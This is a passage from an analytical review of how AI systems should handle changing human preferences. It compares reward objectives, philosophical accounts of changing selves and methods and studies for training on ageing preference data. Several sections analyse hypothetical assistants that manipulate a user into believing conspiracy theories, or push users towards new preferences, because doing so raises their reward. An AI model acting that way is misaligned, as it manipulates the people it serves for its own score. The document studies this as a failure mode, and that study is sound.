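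Derek's later misery illustrates the third failure. As a reluctant poet, he scores each step at −10. The assistant would behave the same way if he scored each step at −10,000, because his later scores never enter the sum. Such an assistant therefore puts no limit on how badly a person may come to regard a life arranged around what they used to want.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, two of which they devised themselves.

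| Objective | Whose scores count | Rationale | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, for that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Moving people into states of mind that give high scores pays off |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Hindsight refines people's judgments | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays off even in one step |
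| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Nothing to gain from changing later preferences | Lock-in, influence away from the initial preferences, and unlimited later misery |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the assistant | People can develop at their own pace | No help in improving on that natural course, and Derek still ends up a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but only under policies that leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Rules out influence entirely | May allow little except inaction |
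| Myopic reward | The person now, for the current step only | An assistant that ignores the future won't plan to change people | Some influence pays off at once, and the assistant is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen state of mind, for every step | Some judgments, such as better informed ones, deserve more trust | Someone has to choose, and serving the chosen preferences can drive the person away from them |
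| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach, each with a veto | No version of the person ends up worse off than without the assistant | A single objection can leave only inaction |

If Bob starts in his natural state, an assistant with the real-time or final objective converts him over a long enough horizon. If Derek has not yet written anything, an assistant with the final, initial, natural shifts or myopic objective pushes him into poetry. The result under the privileged objective depends on which state of mind the designer picks. Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD reliably leave both men alone, but under both of them the assistant does nothing at all, so Diana also stays on the couch.

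The UD in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy $\pi$ meets this condition if every reachable state of mind scores it at least as highly as inaction, $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that no other passing policy can improve on for one state of mind without doing worse for another. This permits some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but would consider staying undecided the worst outcome in any possible state of mind, so the assistant may push Taylor either way. But natural Bob rates each step of inaction at 10 and each conspiracy theory at −100, so a policy that shows him even one conspiracy theory fails the test.

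The test gets harder to pass as the number of states of mind grows. Suppose an assistant serves 500 kinds of user, and each kind independently has a 99% chance of preferring some change to inaction. The chance that all 500 prefer the change is below 1%.

The definition of inaction also matters. Carroll and colleagues define it as the assistant not existing, but a company deciding whether to refresh a reward model would more naturally compare the new assistant with the old one. Suppose most people used to prefer answer A and most now prefer answer B. Any assistant that gives B more often is worse by the old preferences. If the company must reject any assistant that is worse by those preferences, it has to keep the old model, so a rule meant to prevent undue influence would lock in the old preferences.

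### Earlier and later selves

Philosophers faced the same choice long before reward models existed. According to Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead*, Parfit held that a desire gives us no reason to act once we have stopped caring about it, though Luper doubts his argument. If Parfit was right, Derek has no reason to act on his youthful ambition once he has lost it, and an assistant would be mistaken to hold him to it.

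The thesis is easiest to accept for desires that people want satisfied only while they still have them. Someone who asks for answers with headings presumably wants them only as long as they like headings. Philosophers call such desires conditional on their own persistence, and most stylistic preferences in comparison data are probably of this kind. Following current preferences wrongs nobody in these cases. Alice's request to refuse her future orders is different, since she made it precisely because she expected to change her mind. Ordinary comparison data doesn't distinguish the two kinds of preference, because nobody asks annotators what they would want for themselves if their preferences changed.

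Old preferences can also drop out of the data without anyone abandoning them. Luper examines an argument from Parfit's thesis to the conclusion that it doesn't matter how events after our death affect our desires, and finds that it equivocates. Someone who dies still wanting something never stopped caring about it. Similarly, annotators who left a labelling project in 2022 may hold the same views today. If new labels differ only because different people gave them, Parfit's thesis is no reason to discard the old ones.

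Following current preferences also has a drawback if it prevents people from changing. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they value. Tomašev and colleagues conclude from it that holding people to their current values could keep them from having such experiences. Chakrabarty and colleagues' study suggests a small example, since its general readers preferred the AI prose that readers with writing training rejected. If the training caused that difference, which the study didn't test, an assistant that always gave general readers the prose they liked might keep them from acquiring the trained readers' taste.

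Asking people afterwards doesn't settle whether a change was good for them. A popular test for a nudge, a deliberate push towards some choice, is whether the people it affects judge themselves better off. Paul and Sunstein objected that this test often gives the wrong answer when the nudge changes a person's values, since the approval may come only from the new values. Bob's change would pass the test because he ends up a contented believer. The philosopher Pettigrew has looked for a better test. As Carroll and colleagues read him, he proposes that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. They regard ParetoUD as a generalization of his idea.

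Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, deals with the wider question of how to choose when the choice will change one's values. He had faced it himself, in deciding whether to adopt a child. His current values might tell him to remain child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might endorse adopting. His answer is to treat a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and to choose by a weighted average of their utilities:

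$$U(o)=\sum_i w_i\,U_i(o),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

where $U_i(o)$ is how self $i$ values outcome $o$ and $w_i$ is that self's weight.

Give natural Bob a weight of $w$ and influenced Bob the rest. Each step of conspiracy theories is then worth $-100w+100(1-w)$, and each step of inaction is worth $10w-100(1-w)$. With equal weights these come to 0 and −45, so the assistant converts Bob. It leaves him alone only if natural Bob has at least 65% of the weight. An advantage of the average over the real-time sum is that adding a constant to one self's scores doesn't change the assistant's choice, because every self scores every option. But a self whose scores are further apart still has more influence on that choice. Influenced Bob's scores are 200 points apart and natural Bob's only 110.

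A company that pools old and new records is doing something like this, whether or not it means to. In the earlier example where three quarters of the records were old, the weighted average of the two periods' reward gaps is 0.5, close to the pooled model's 0.47. But the weights came from how many labels the company happened to buy in each period, and Pettigrew would want a reason for choosing them.

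He hasn't persuaded everyone that good reasons are available. Carroll and colleagues doubt that his theory can easily guide a series of decisions. Someone who sets the weights afresh at every step can make a plan and later abandon it, even if the weights are sensible. The group also wonders whether weights and utilities are separate, since natural Bob's hatred of conspiracy theories may already include his view of how much a happy believer's opinion should count.

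### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think preferences are the wrong target. They accept that an assistant could sometimes aim for what a person would want if better informed, which handles changes that come from learning. But when a person's values change in some other way, such as through drift or an act of will, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so this approach gives no reason to favor them. They also find averaging over a person's selves at different times unsatisfactory, because it doesn't settle how much weight each self should get and ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person.

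Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with the norms of its role instead. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Preferences remain useful as evidence. Annotators are usually told to judge whether answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, so their choices reflect a standard and may reveal little about what they would personally enjoy. In this account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person values and leaves hard choices to that person. It also lets the person's values grow and change in acceptable ways, without manipulating or restricting them.

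This account has advantages for dealing with ageing data. Bai and colleagues' air-fare comparison has gone out of date, but the norm behind it, that an assistant shouldn't state what it has no way of knowing, needs no revision. A norm against manipulation can also distinguish Bob from Diana, because it concerns how a change of mind comes about. But it is not straightforward to say which changes are acceptable, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge.

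Norms change as well, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to adapt when they do. This raises the question of which moment's norms an assistant should serve. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, for instance, followed different priorities in training and in the final evaluation, and no single policy for answering a harmful request is best under both. Carroll and colleagues note that their model extends easily to a whole society, with $\theta$ standing for its collective preferences, but $\theta$ could instead stand for the norms in force. An assistant trained under one norm and judged under the next would then be in the same position as one that serves natural Bob's preferences and is judged by influenced Bob's.

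An assistant also has to learn what a norm requires in particular cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training it on human judgments of how an ideal assistant would behave. Those judgments come from particular people at a particular time, and users can later come to understand words such as "harmful" or "respectful" differently while the written norm stays the same. A reward model trained to recognise harmful answers can therefore become outdated in the same way as one trained to recognise pleasing ones.

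Norms do offer a better way to decide when an old standard has lost its authority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate its norms. A norm that people adopted openly can remain in force until they openly replace it, and everyone can know when that happened. A gradual shift in users' ratings would then be a reason to reopen the discussion, but would not by itself change what the assistant should do. Alice and her assistant, for example, could agree in advance on how she may cancel her instruction, perhaps with a day's delay.

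Negotiation is slow, though, and people may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI system could then follow the norms people would hypothetically agree on. Someone has to predict those norms, presumably from evidence about what people accepted in the past, and that prediction can go out of date.

They also suggest that AI systems might one day help people negotiate new norms. Such an assistant could shift the standard by which people later judge it, as Bob's assistant did. People's agreement to the new norm would then be weak evidence in its favour, unless some of them had formed their views without the assistant's help.

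## Training on preference data of different ages: calculation and simulation

A developer who wants a reward model to reflect people's present preferences must decide how much old preference data to use. Discarding old data leaves fewer judgments to learn from, but keeping it biases the reward model towards what people used to want. If preferences change at a steady rate, a short calculation gives the best compromise.

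### How much of the past to keep

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its users currently prefer short answers to long ones, and the share rises by $v$ every month. The company averages the judgments from the last $W$ months. Those judgments are $W/2$ months old on average, so the estimate lags the truth by $vW/2$. It is also subject to chance. If one month's judgments give an estimate with variance $A$, then $W$ months' judgments give one with variance $A/W$. The expected squared error is

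$$E(W)=\Big(\frac{vW}{2}\Big)^2+\frac{A}{W}$$

which is lowest when

$$W^3=\frac{2A}{v^2}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company collects 100 judgments a month on this point and opinion moves by one percentage point a month. With opinion close to evenly split, $A$ is 0.25/100, or 0.0025. $W^3$ is then 50, and the best window is about 3.7 months.

| Months of data used | Lag (points) | Typical sampling error (points) | Combined error (points) |
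|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| 24 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |

A company doesn't need to use exactly the best window, since six months of data do almost as well as 3.7 months. Because of the cube root, an error in the assumed speed of change also causes a proportionally smaller error in the window. If opinion moved ten times more slowly than assumed, the best window would be 17 months, less than five times as long.

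Buying more labels reduces the error less than it would if opinion were stable. With 1,000 judgments a month instead of 100, the best window shrinks to 1.7 months and the combined error falls from 3.2 points to 1.5, a factor of 2.2. If opinion were stable, ten times the data would cut the error by a factor of 3.2. To halve the error, the company needs eight times as many labels a month, when four times as many would be enough if opinion were stable.

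The calculation also suggests that one window won't suit a whole dataset. If only five judgments a month concern medical advice and opinion on it changes just as fast, the best window for those judgments is ten months. If opinion on medical advice doesn't change at all, it's best to keep all of them.

After a sudden change, the best window starts at the change. In the earlier example, the share preferring answer A drops from 73% to 27%. One week later, an average of the roughly 25 judgments collected since the drop would typically miss the new share by 9 points, while an average of the past year's judgments would miss it by about 45.

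In practice nobody hands the company a value for $v$. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves that an algorithm can choose a good window without one. Write $P_t$ for the distribution that produced the record at time $t$, and $r$ for the number of most recent records used. Apart from a constant factor and a slowly growing logarithmic term, the algorithm's error is at most

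$$\min_{r}\Big[\frac{1}{\sqrt r}+\max_{t<r}\lVert P_T-P_{T-t}\rVert\Big]$$

The first term is sampling error, and the second is the largest difference between today's distribution and any other in the window. So the algorithm does about as well as this bound would allow if the drift were known in advance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) describes such a search in a simpler setting. The search starts from the latest record and lengthens the window as long as the data pass a test.

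The weakness of this approach for preference data is that $P_t$ covers everything about a record. A new labelling firm or a wave of requests on a new topic would shorten the window, even though the old labels were still true.

### Discounting by age

A window treats a record as fully valid until the day it drops out. The method that Son and colleagues propose, non-stationary DPO, lets a record's influence fade instead. It starts from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the reward depends on time:

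$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,t)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t)-r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

The developer wants the reward at the present step, $T$, and has records from steps 1 to $T-1$. Each record enters the loss with a weight that shrinks with its age:

$$L(r)=-\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i},T)-r(x_i,y_{l,i},T)\big),\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

The method then rewrites this loss in terms of the policy, as DPO does. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a record 14 steps older than the newest counts about half as much, and one 99 steps older counts 0.6% as much. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

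For a simple average of a steadily changing quantity with a long history, a discount of $\gamma$ gives exactly the same lag and sampling variance as a window of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For example, a $\gamma$ of 0.95 corresponds to a window of 39 steps. Discounting therefore has the same trade-off between lag and sampling variance, and choosing $\gamma$ is as hard as choosing the window length $W$.

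Son and colleagues choose it with a variation budget, which is an upper limit on how far preferences move in total. Let $\theta^*_t$ be the list of $d$ numbers that describes the best policy at step $t$. The budget $B_T$ satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta^*_{t+1}-\theta^*_t\rVert\le B_T$$

One large jump and many small steps can use up the same budget, so the developer doesn't have to know when preferences changed. A preference that swings away and comes back uses the budget twice. The recommended discount is

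$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

When preferences drift more, $\gamma$ should be smaller. But the theory assumes that the developer knows $B_T$, which no preference dataset includes.

With this discount, the paper proves a limit on regret, the shortfall in expected reward compared with the best policy for present preferences. For $n$ records the limit is of order

$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

up to logarithmic factors, whereas standard methods achieve $n^{-1/2}$ when preferences are fixed. To halve the limit, a developer needs 16 times as many records under drift and four times as many without it. The proof covers only policies whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features, which is a considerable simplification of a language model.

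The rate looks better than it is because it holds the budget $B_T$ fixed while $n$ grows. The theory assumes that every time step contributes a similar number of records, so a larger $n$ means a longer history. If preferences keep moving at a constant speed, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the upper limit on the error rises as $n^{1/4}$. The actual error may not rise, since the formula gives only an upper limit. In the window calculation, the error levels off because adding records from before the window doesn't reduce it.

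### Experiments with manufactured drift

Son and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, all with drift they created themselves. In the simplest, eight numbers describe what a simulated judge likes. The judge cares about half of the features for the first 33 steps, shifts gradually to the other half over the next 33, and keeps that preference for the last 34. Each step supplies 20 comparisons. Ordinary DPO did worst at predicting the judge's choices at step 101, while discounting kept accuracy above 80% for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97.

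This wide range is encouraging, but it is partly due to the experiment's design. Preferences stopped changing with a third of the steps left, so a method only had to concentrate on data from those last steps. The test would have been harder if the judge's preferences had still been changing at step 100. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, about 83% of the total weight falls on the last third. The recommended formula would set $\gamma$ to about 0.94, since the rotation uses a budget of about 3.1. A window of 33 steps eventually did as well as discounting but needed more training. A window of 10 steps trained even more slowly, and windows long enough to include data from the rotation lost accuracy.

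The other experiments used the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. One started from a dataset of survey questions on global issues, with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. The labels followed opinion in the United States at first, then shifted gradually to opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting predicted the final country's preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time.

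The experiment simulates drift by switching from Americans' survey answers to Germans', rather than by tracking a real change in opinion. To make the drift large enough, Son and colleagues kept only answers whose shares in the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. This removed the questions on which opinion would have stayed roughly the same, for which old labels are still useful. The experiment therefore shows what discounting older data can do after a large shift in preferences, and the researchers chose the size of that shift.

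A third set of tests changed the labeller abruptly. The researchers took 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and assigned them at random to 100 time steps. One open reward model labelled the pairs before a switch at step 51, 66 or 81, and a different one labelled the rest and the test pairs. They also varied the share of training pairs on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. A similar test on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score. When the labellers disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, discounting beat the methods that ignore time by up to 20 points.

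A simple calculation explains the size of that gap. Suppose the labellers disagree on 90% of pairs and the switch comes at step 81. Then 80% of the records are old and 90% of those contradict the new labeller, so 72% of the training labels are wrong by the test's standard. A method that weights all the labels equally learns mostly the old labeller's preferences.

On UltraFeedback, discounting brought no advantage when the labellers disagreed on up to 70% of the pairs. Two labellers who disagree that often agree less than they would by chance. Even the mildest switch between labellers was therefore a larger change than one would expect in the public's view of chatbot answers over a year or two. If the result carries over to real data, discounting would make little difference in ordinary cases but would matter after preferences had nearly reversed.

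Discounting also did no harm when the labels never changed, so Son and colleagues suggest using it as a precaution. This may be too favorable to discounting, because their labels came from a reward model, which always labels the same pair the same way. A trainer can ignore much of such data without losing much. Human labels are noisier, as the disagreements among OpenAI's contractors showed, and effectively discarding three fifths of them could do more harm.

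For the harmlessness prompts, the researchers also chose $\gamma$ with a formula that uses the date of the switch. If the switch comes at step 80, for example, the formula gives a $\gamma$ of 0.77, and every record from before the switch gets less than 1% of the weight of the newest record. A developer who knew that date could delete the old records instead.

A discount weights labels by age alone, regardless of why they changed. Son and colleagues count a change in who is asked as one cause of drift, so their method would give more weight to labels from a careless new firm than to those from a good earlier one. It also gives less weight to older judgments on rare topics that nobody has labelled again. Using Carroll and colleagues' terms, they note that the method privileges present preferences and then fixes them for the assistant's later users. The trained policy starts to go out of date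 as soon as the company releases it, and how soon to replace it depends on both the discount and the interval between refreshes.

### Telling the model the date, or the whole story

Instead of giving old records less weight, a developer could label them with their dates and let the model learn what changed. The date would then no longer be hidden context. Son and colleagues tried this in the survey experiment by adding the time step to each prompt, and it did not help meaningfully. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that step 101 never appears in the training data, so the model has to work out from the earlier steps both that the number matters and which way opinion was heading. They tried it only with Llama 2, and a more capable model might do better.

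An assistant with a long memory has much more information than the date alone. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can use six months of conversation to tell which of a user's preferences are still current. In its opening example, a user likes discussing philosophy through Socratic questions. She then becomes a chief executive and wants direct frameworks instead, but she never says so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant should answer in the new style.

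The researchers generated such histories for 360 simulated users, averaging about 4,300 turns each. A program first selected which preferences would change and after which life event, and language models then wrote the conversations. Each of the 4,245 questions offers five answers that suit different preferences. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong answers suits the old preference, which makes it possible to distinguish an assistant that relies on an outdated preference from one that errs for another reason.

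All 25 models tested were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 4.2). Some of that gap could come from one set of questions being harder, since the changed and unchanged preferences appear in different questions. When the models were wrong, they picked the outdated answer 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong answers.

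Most of the errors have another cause. The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the history. A looser filter raised average accuracy by about 12 points, but the gap between changed and unchanged preferences stayed similar. The gap widened to 5.7 points in a version with shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks.

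In a smaller test of newer models, Li, Paranjape and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 scored 58%, slightly below their scores with the full history, so finding the right passages was not the obstacle. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user states the change in preference, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4. The models' main difficulty was inferring a new preference from an event.

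Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it saw only the ten turns of the history that a keyword search ranked highest. A conversation about a promotion shares few words with a question about being liked, and the search found the crucial conversation slightly less often than a random draw would have.

It is debatable whether an assistant should make such inferences at all, since many chief executives enjoy Socratic questions. People do seem to make the inferences that the benchmark counts as correct. When three annotators saw the old preference and the user's messages about the event, the majority chose the intended new preference on 87% of 60 questions. But this shows only that the annotators would make the same guess, and the users are simulated.

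The paper also reports a 13-week study of 160 real people. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By that measure, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences, though some of these changes may reflect careless ratings. An assistant that revised its estimate of a user's preferences after every piece of personal news would usually be wrong. Asking the user is probably better, given how much the models gained from a single explicit sentence.

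### Learning a new reward from a few choices

A few recent choices could serve the same purpose as that sentence. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a model on the choices of many kinds of people. When a new kind of person appears, the model takes a few of that person's choices as input and predicts the next one without retraining. If public taste changed, a developer could replace the examples without changing the model.

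Their first result is that a very simple version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, keeps making wrong predictions for some people even with unlimited examples. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, $r=\phi^\top\theta$. The network codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the difference in features between the two options, and averages the results over all the examples. It then applies one fixed linear rule to that average. Because the logistic curve flattens out for strong preferences, the average is a distorted measure of $\theta$, and one linear rule can't correct the distortion for everybody.

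Sun and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit of binary choices, but the proof shows only that this particular shortcut cannot recover $\theta$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a larger reward gap produces a more lopsided split, so repeated choices reveal how strong a preference is. Fitting the person's choices in the ordinary way would recover $\theta$ from enough varied comparisons.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decision-making, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick choices. If $g$ is the reward gap, $z$ the choice and $t$ the time taken, then

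$$\mathbb{E}[z]=\tanh\!\Big(\frac g2\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{1}{2g}\tanh\!\Big(\frac g2\Big),\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}=2g$$

For a gap of 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23. For a gap of 2, the average choice is 0.76 and the average time is 0.19. When the gap doubles, the ratio of average choice to average time also doubles, from 2 to 4, so a linear rule is now enough.

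Response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from 69% to 88% on simulated people unlike those in the training data. For familiar kinds of people, they lowered accuracy slightly, from 93% to 91%. The test on real people used 42 participants choosing between pairs of foods, with some held back as the unfamiliar group. For that group, response times raised accuracy from 58% to 61% after four example choices, and from 63% to 71% after 16.

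These gains would be harder to get from people who compare chatbot answers. The time someone takes to choose between two long answers depends heavily on their length, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice. The experiment described each food choice with five numbers based on the participant's own ratings. Describing what people like in a chatbot would presumably take many more numbers, and therefore more examples. The unfamiliar participants were also different people, not the same people at a later date, so the experiment tests pool change rather than preference change. Even if the method works for preference change and avoids retraining, someone still has to collect up-to-date choices.

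### Keeping what earlier training taught

Research on lifelong alignment starts from the opposite worry, that training an existing assistant further on new preferences may make it worse at what it learned before. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model on six preference datasets in turn, covering goals such as following instructions, being helpful, avoiding harm and answering truthfully. They measured how much the model's performance on each earlier dataset had changed by the end.

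An AI judge's scores on the earlier datasets fell by an average of 9.2 points with plain sequential training but rose by 1.3 with LifeAlign. Two measures of word overlap with reference answers fell even further under plain training, but they can fall just because the model words its answers differently. LifeAlign's final results were close to those of a model trained on all six datasets at once.

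The method has three parts. It mixes stored examples from earlier datasets into each new round of training, and for this it keeps 20% of every dataset in a buffer, dropping the oldest when the buffer is full. It changes the DPO loss so that pairs the model already gets right have little influence:

$$L=-\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2\log\sigma(m)$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer. Finally, it filters the resulting change to the model's parameters. It discards the weaker parts as noise and halves whatever overlaps with changes from earlier rounds.

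All of this protects old preferences, which is right if they still hold. The six datasets concern different things, so a model can satisfy all of them. If the new data reverse the old, the same protections hinder the update. Suppose 73% of people used to prefer answer A and 73% now prefer B, and the buffer supplies one old record for every five new ones. A model fitted to this mixture in the ordinary way would estimate that only 65% prefer B. LifeAlign's loss doesn't avoid this, because once the model has learned the new preference, the loss counts the replayed old records as mistakes and gives them close to full weight again.

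*Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two situations. In the first, an assistant loses a behaviour that people still want. In the second, an old norm and a new one are incompatible, and somebody has to decide between them. According to the survey, most existing methods deal only with the first. In the second, the standard score for forgetting penalises a model for correctly abandoning an outdated preference, because the model then does worse on the old test.

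Discounting and lifelong alignment therefore suit different parts of the same dataset. A developer might want a model to forget last year's taste in headings but keep last year's judgments about dangerous requests. Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest building this separation into the model, with safety constraints in layers that later training can't alter and preferences about helpfulness in small add-on modules that are easy to replace. The developer would still have to decide which judgments should last.

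## Asking the same people again: repeated surveys and repeated labelling

In the experiments on discounting and lifelong alignment, researchers chose how much preferences would change. Researchers can learn how often real judgments change by asking the same person the same question twice. This test-retest method is the standard measure of an annotator's consistency, according to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), though it takes time and money.

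People asked the same question twice may choose differently even if their preferences haven't changed. If a labeller picks the response they prefer 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 1, then two independent choices between the same pair of responses will differ 39% of the time.

### Five sessions of kidney allocation

Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They gave eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The researchers invited participants to five sessions of 60 choices each, about 45 hours apart on average. The results cover the 404 people who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five, which took them a little over eight days.

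Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order each time so that people would not recognise them. In the two easiest, seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. In the two hardest, the facts split four against four. For each participant and each repeated choice, the researchers calculated response stability:

$$RS=\frac{\text{times the participant chose their usual patient}}{\text{times the participant saw the choice}}$$

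This runs from 0.5, for someone who chose each patient equally often, to 1. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice.

Fixed preferences with reward gaps of roughly 1.4 to 2.8 would produce the same figures, so the figures alone are not evidence of preference change. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because people were less stable on choices they found hard, when they weighed more facts, and when they took longer. But random error around a fixed preference also causes more reversals on hard choices, where the reward gap is small. Each choice appeared twice per session, so a better check would compare how often people contradicted themselves within a session and between sessions days apart. If only noise were at work, the two rates would be the same, but the stability measure pools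 them.

The other measure, model stability, uses all 60 choices. The researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's choices in each session, then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. If the models agree on a share $p_{obs}$ of the pairs and would agree on $p_{exp}$ by chance, then

$$MS=\frac{p_{obs}-p_{exp}}{1-p_{exp}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A model fitted to 60 choices is imprecise, so some disagreement is inevitable. But imprecision alone would not make the models disagree more as the sessions get further apart, and they did, slightly (a rank correlation of −0.12 between stability and the time gap). This is the study's best evidence that some preferences changed, but it is weak, partly because the longest gaps always involve a late session, when people may have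 been tired or bored.

### Who was hard to predict, and why

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure. This gave 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and 104 who were stable on only one. When a small neural network was trained on each person's own choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. When the researchers instead trained GPT-2 on everyone's choices together, the gap was only 5 points, but that model did worse for every group.

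The researchers also tested whether a model trained on one session got worse at predicting later ones. For the unstable group, error rose significantly with the number of choices since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. The rise was modest, since judging by the paper's regression, a tenfold increase in that number added about 1 to 5 points to the group's error. The group's models were already 6 to 16 points worse than the stable group's immediately after training, partly because the researchers had selected this group for disagreement between its sessions.

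Over the sessions, the people with stable answers came to rely on fewer facts and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. The unstable group kept using many facts and changed how much weight they gave each one. The paper reports that this shift in weights grew strongly over time, but its measure is a running total of the changes between sessions, so it can't fall, and random error alone would make it grow.

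Keswani and colleagues discuss several possible causes, which call for different remedies.

| Possible cause | What the choices would look like | What to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection: people reconsider what matters | Weights move in a consistent direction | Mostly recent choices |
| Simplification: people work out which facts matter most to them | Later choices depend on fewer facts | Mostly later choices |
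| Fatigue: people save effort | Later choices depend on fewer facts | Mostly earlier choices |
| Noise: attention or mood varies | Weights vary without direction | All choices, with a method that tolerates wrong labels |

Simplification and fatigue look the same in people's choices, but simplification is a reason to trust the later answers and fatigue is a reason to discard them. Collecting more choices of the same kind would not distinguish the two, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. This would help, but people's accounts of their own decisions are imperfect. When participants rated how much each fact had influenced them, the ratings of those with the most stable answers matched their choices least, probably because they reported being influenced by facts they had hardly used.

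The study covers only days, and laypeople facing hypothetical patients. It cannot show how much the same people would change in a year.

### When the labelling job changes the labels

Preference datasets sometimes contain accidental repeats. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 136 of those pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

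They then classified 44 of these cases in which the request, the answer and the model were the same. They called 25 non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one. In another 14, the person seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. For example, someone gave scores of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

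Non-attitudes made up 57% of the classified cases, but this figure is weak evidence about preference labels in general because the researchers had picked these cases for their inconsistency. The categories also depend on a judgment about content, since a greeting counts as a non-attitude on the grounds that nobody could plausibly care about it. Distinguishing non-attitudes from constructed preferences is still useful to a developer planning a refresh, because new scores for greetings would be as uninformative as the old ones, while a clearer question might turn a constructed preference into a usable label. A changed score can also come from standard drift.

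Inconsistent annotators can also differ from others in what they prefer. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the requests. If a company started screening its annotators for consistency, its labels might therefore become stricter even though no annotator had changed their mind. Part of the link may come from the rating scale itself, since a person who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

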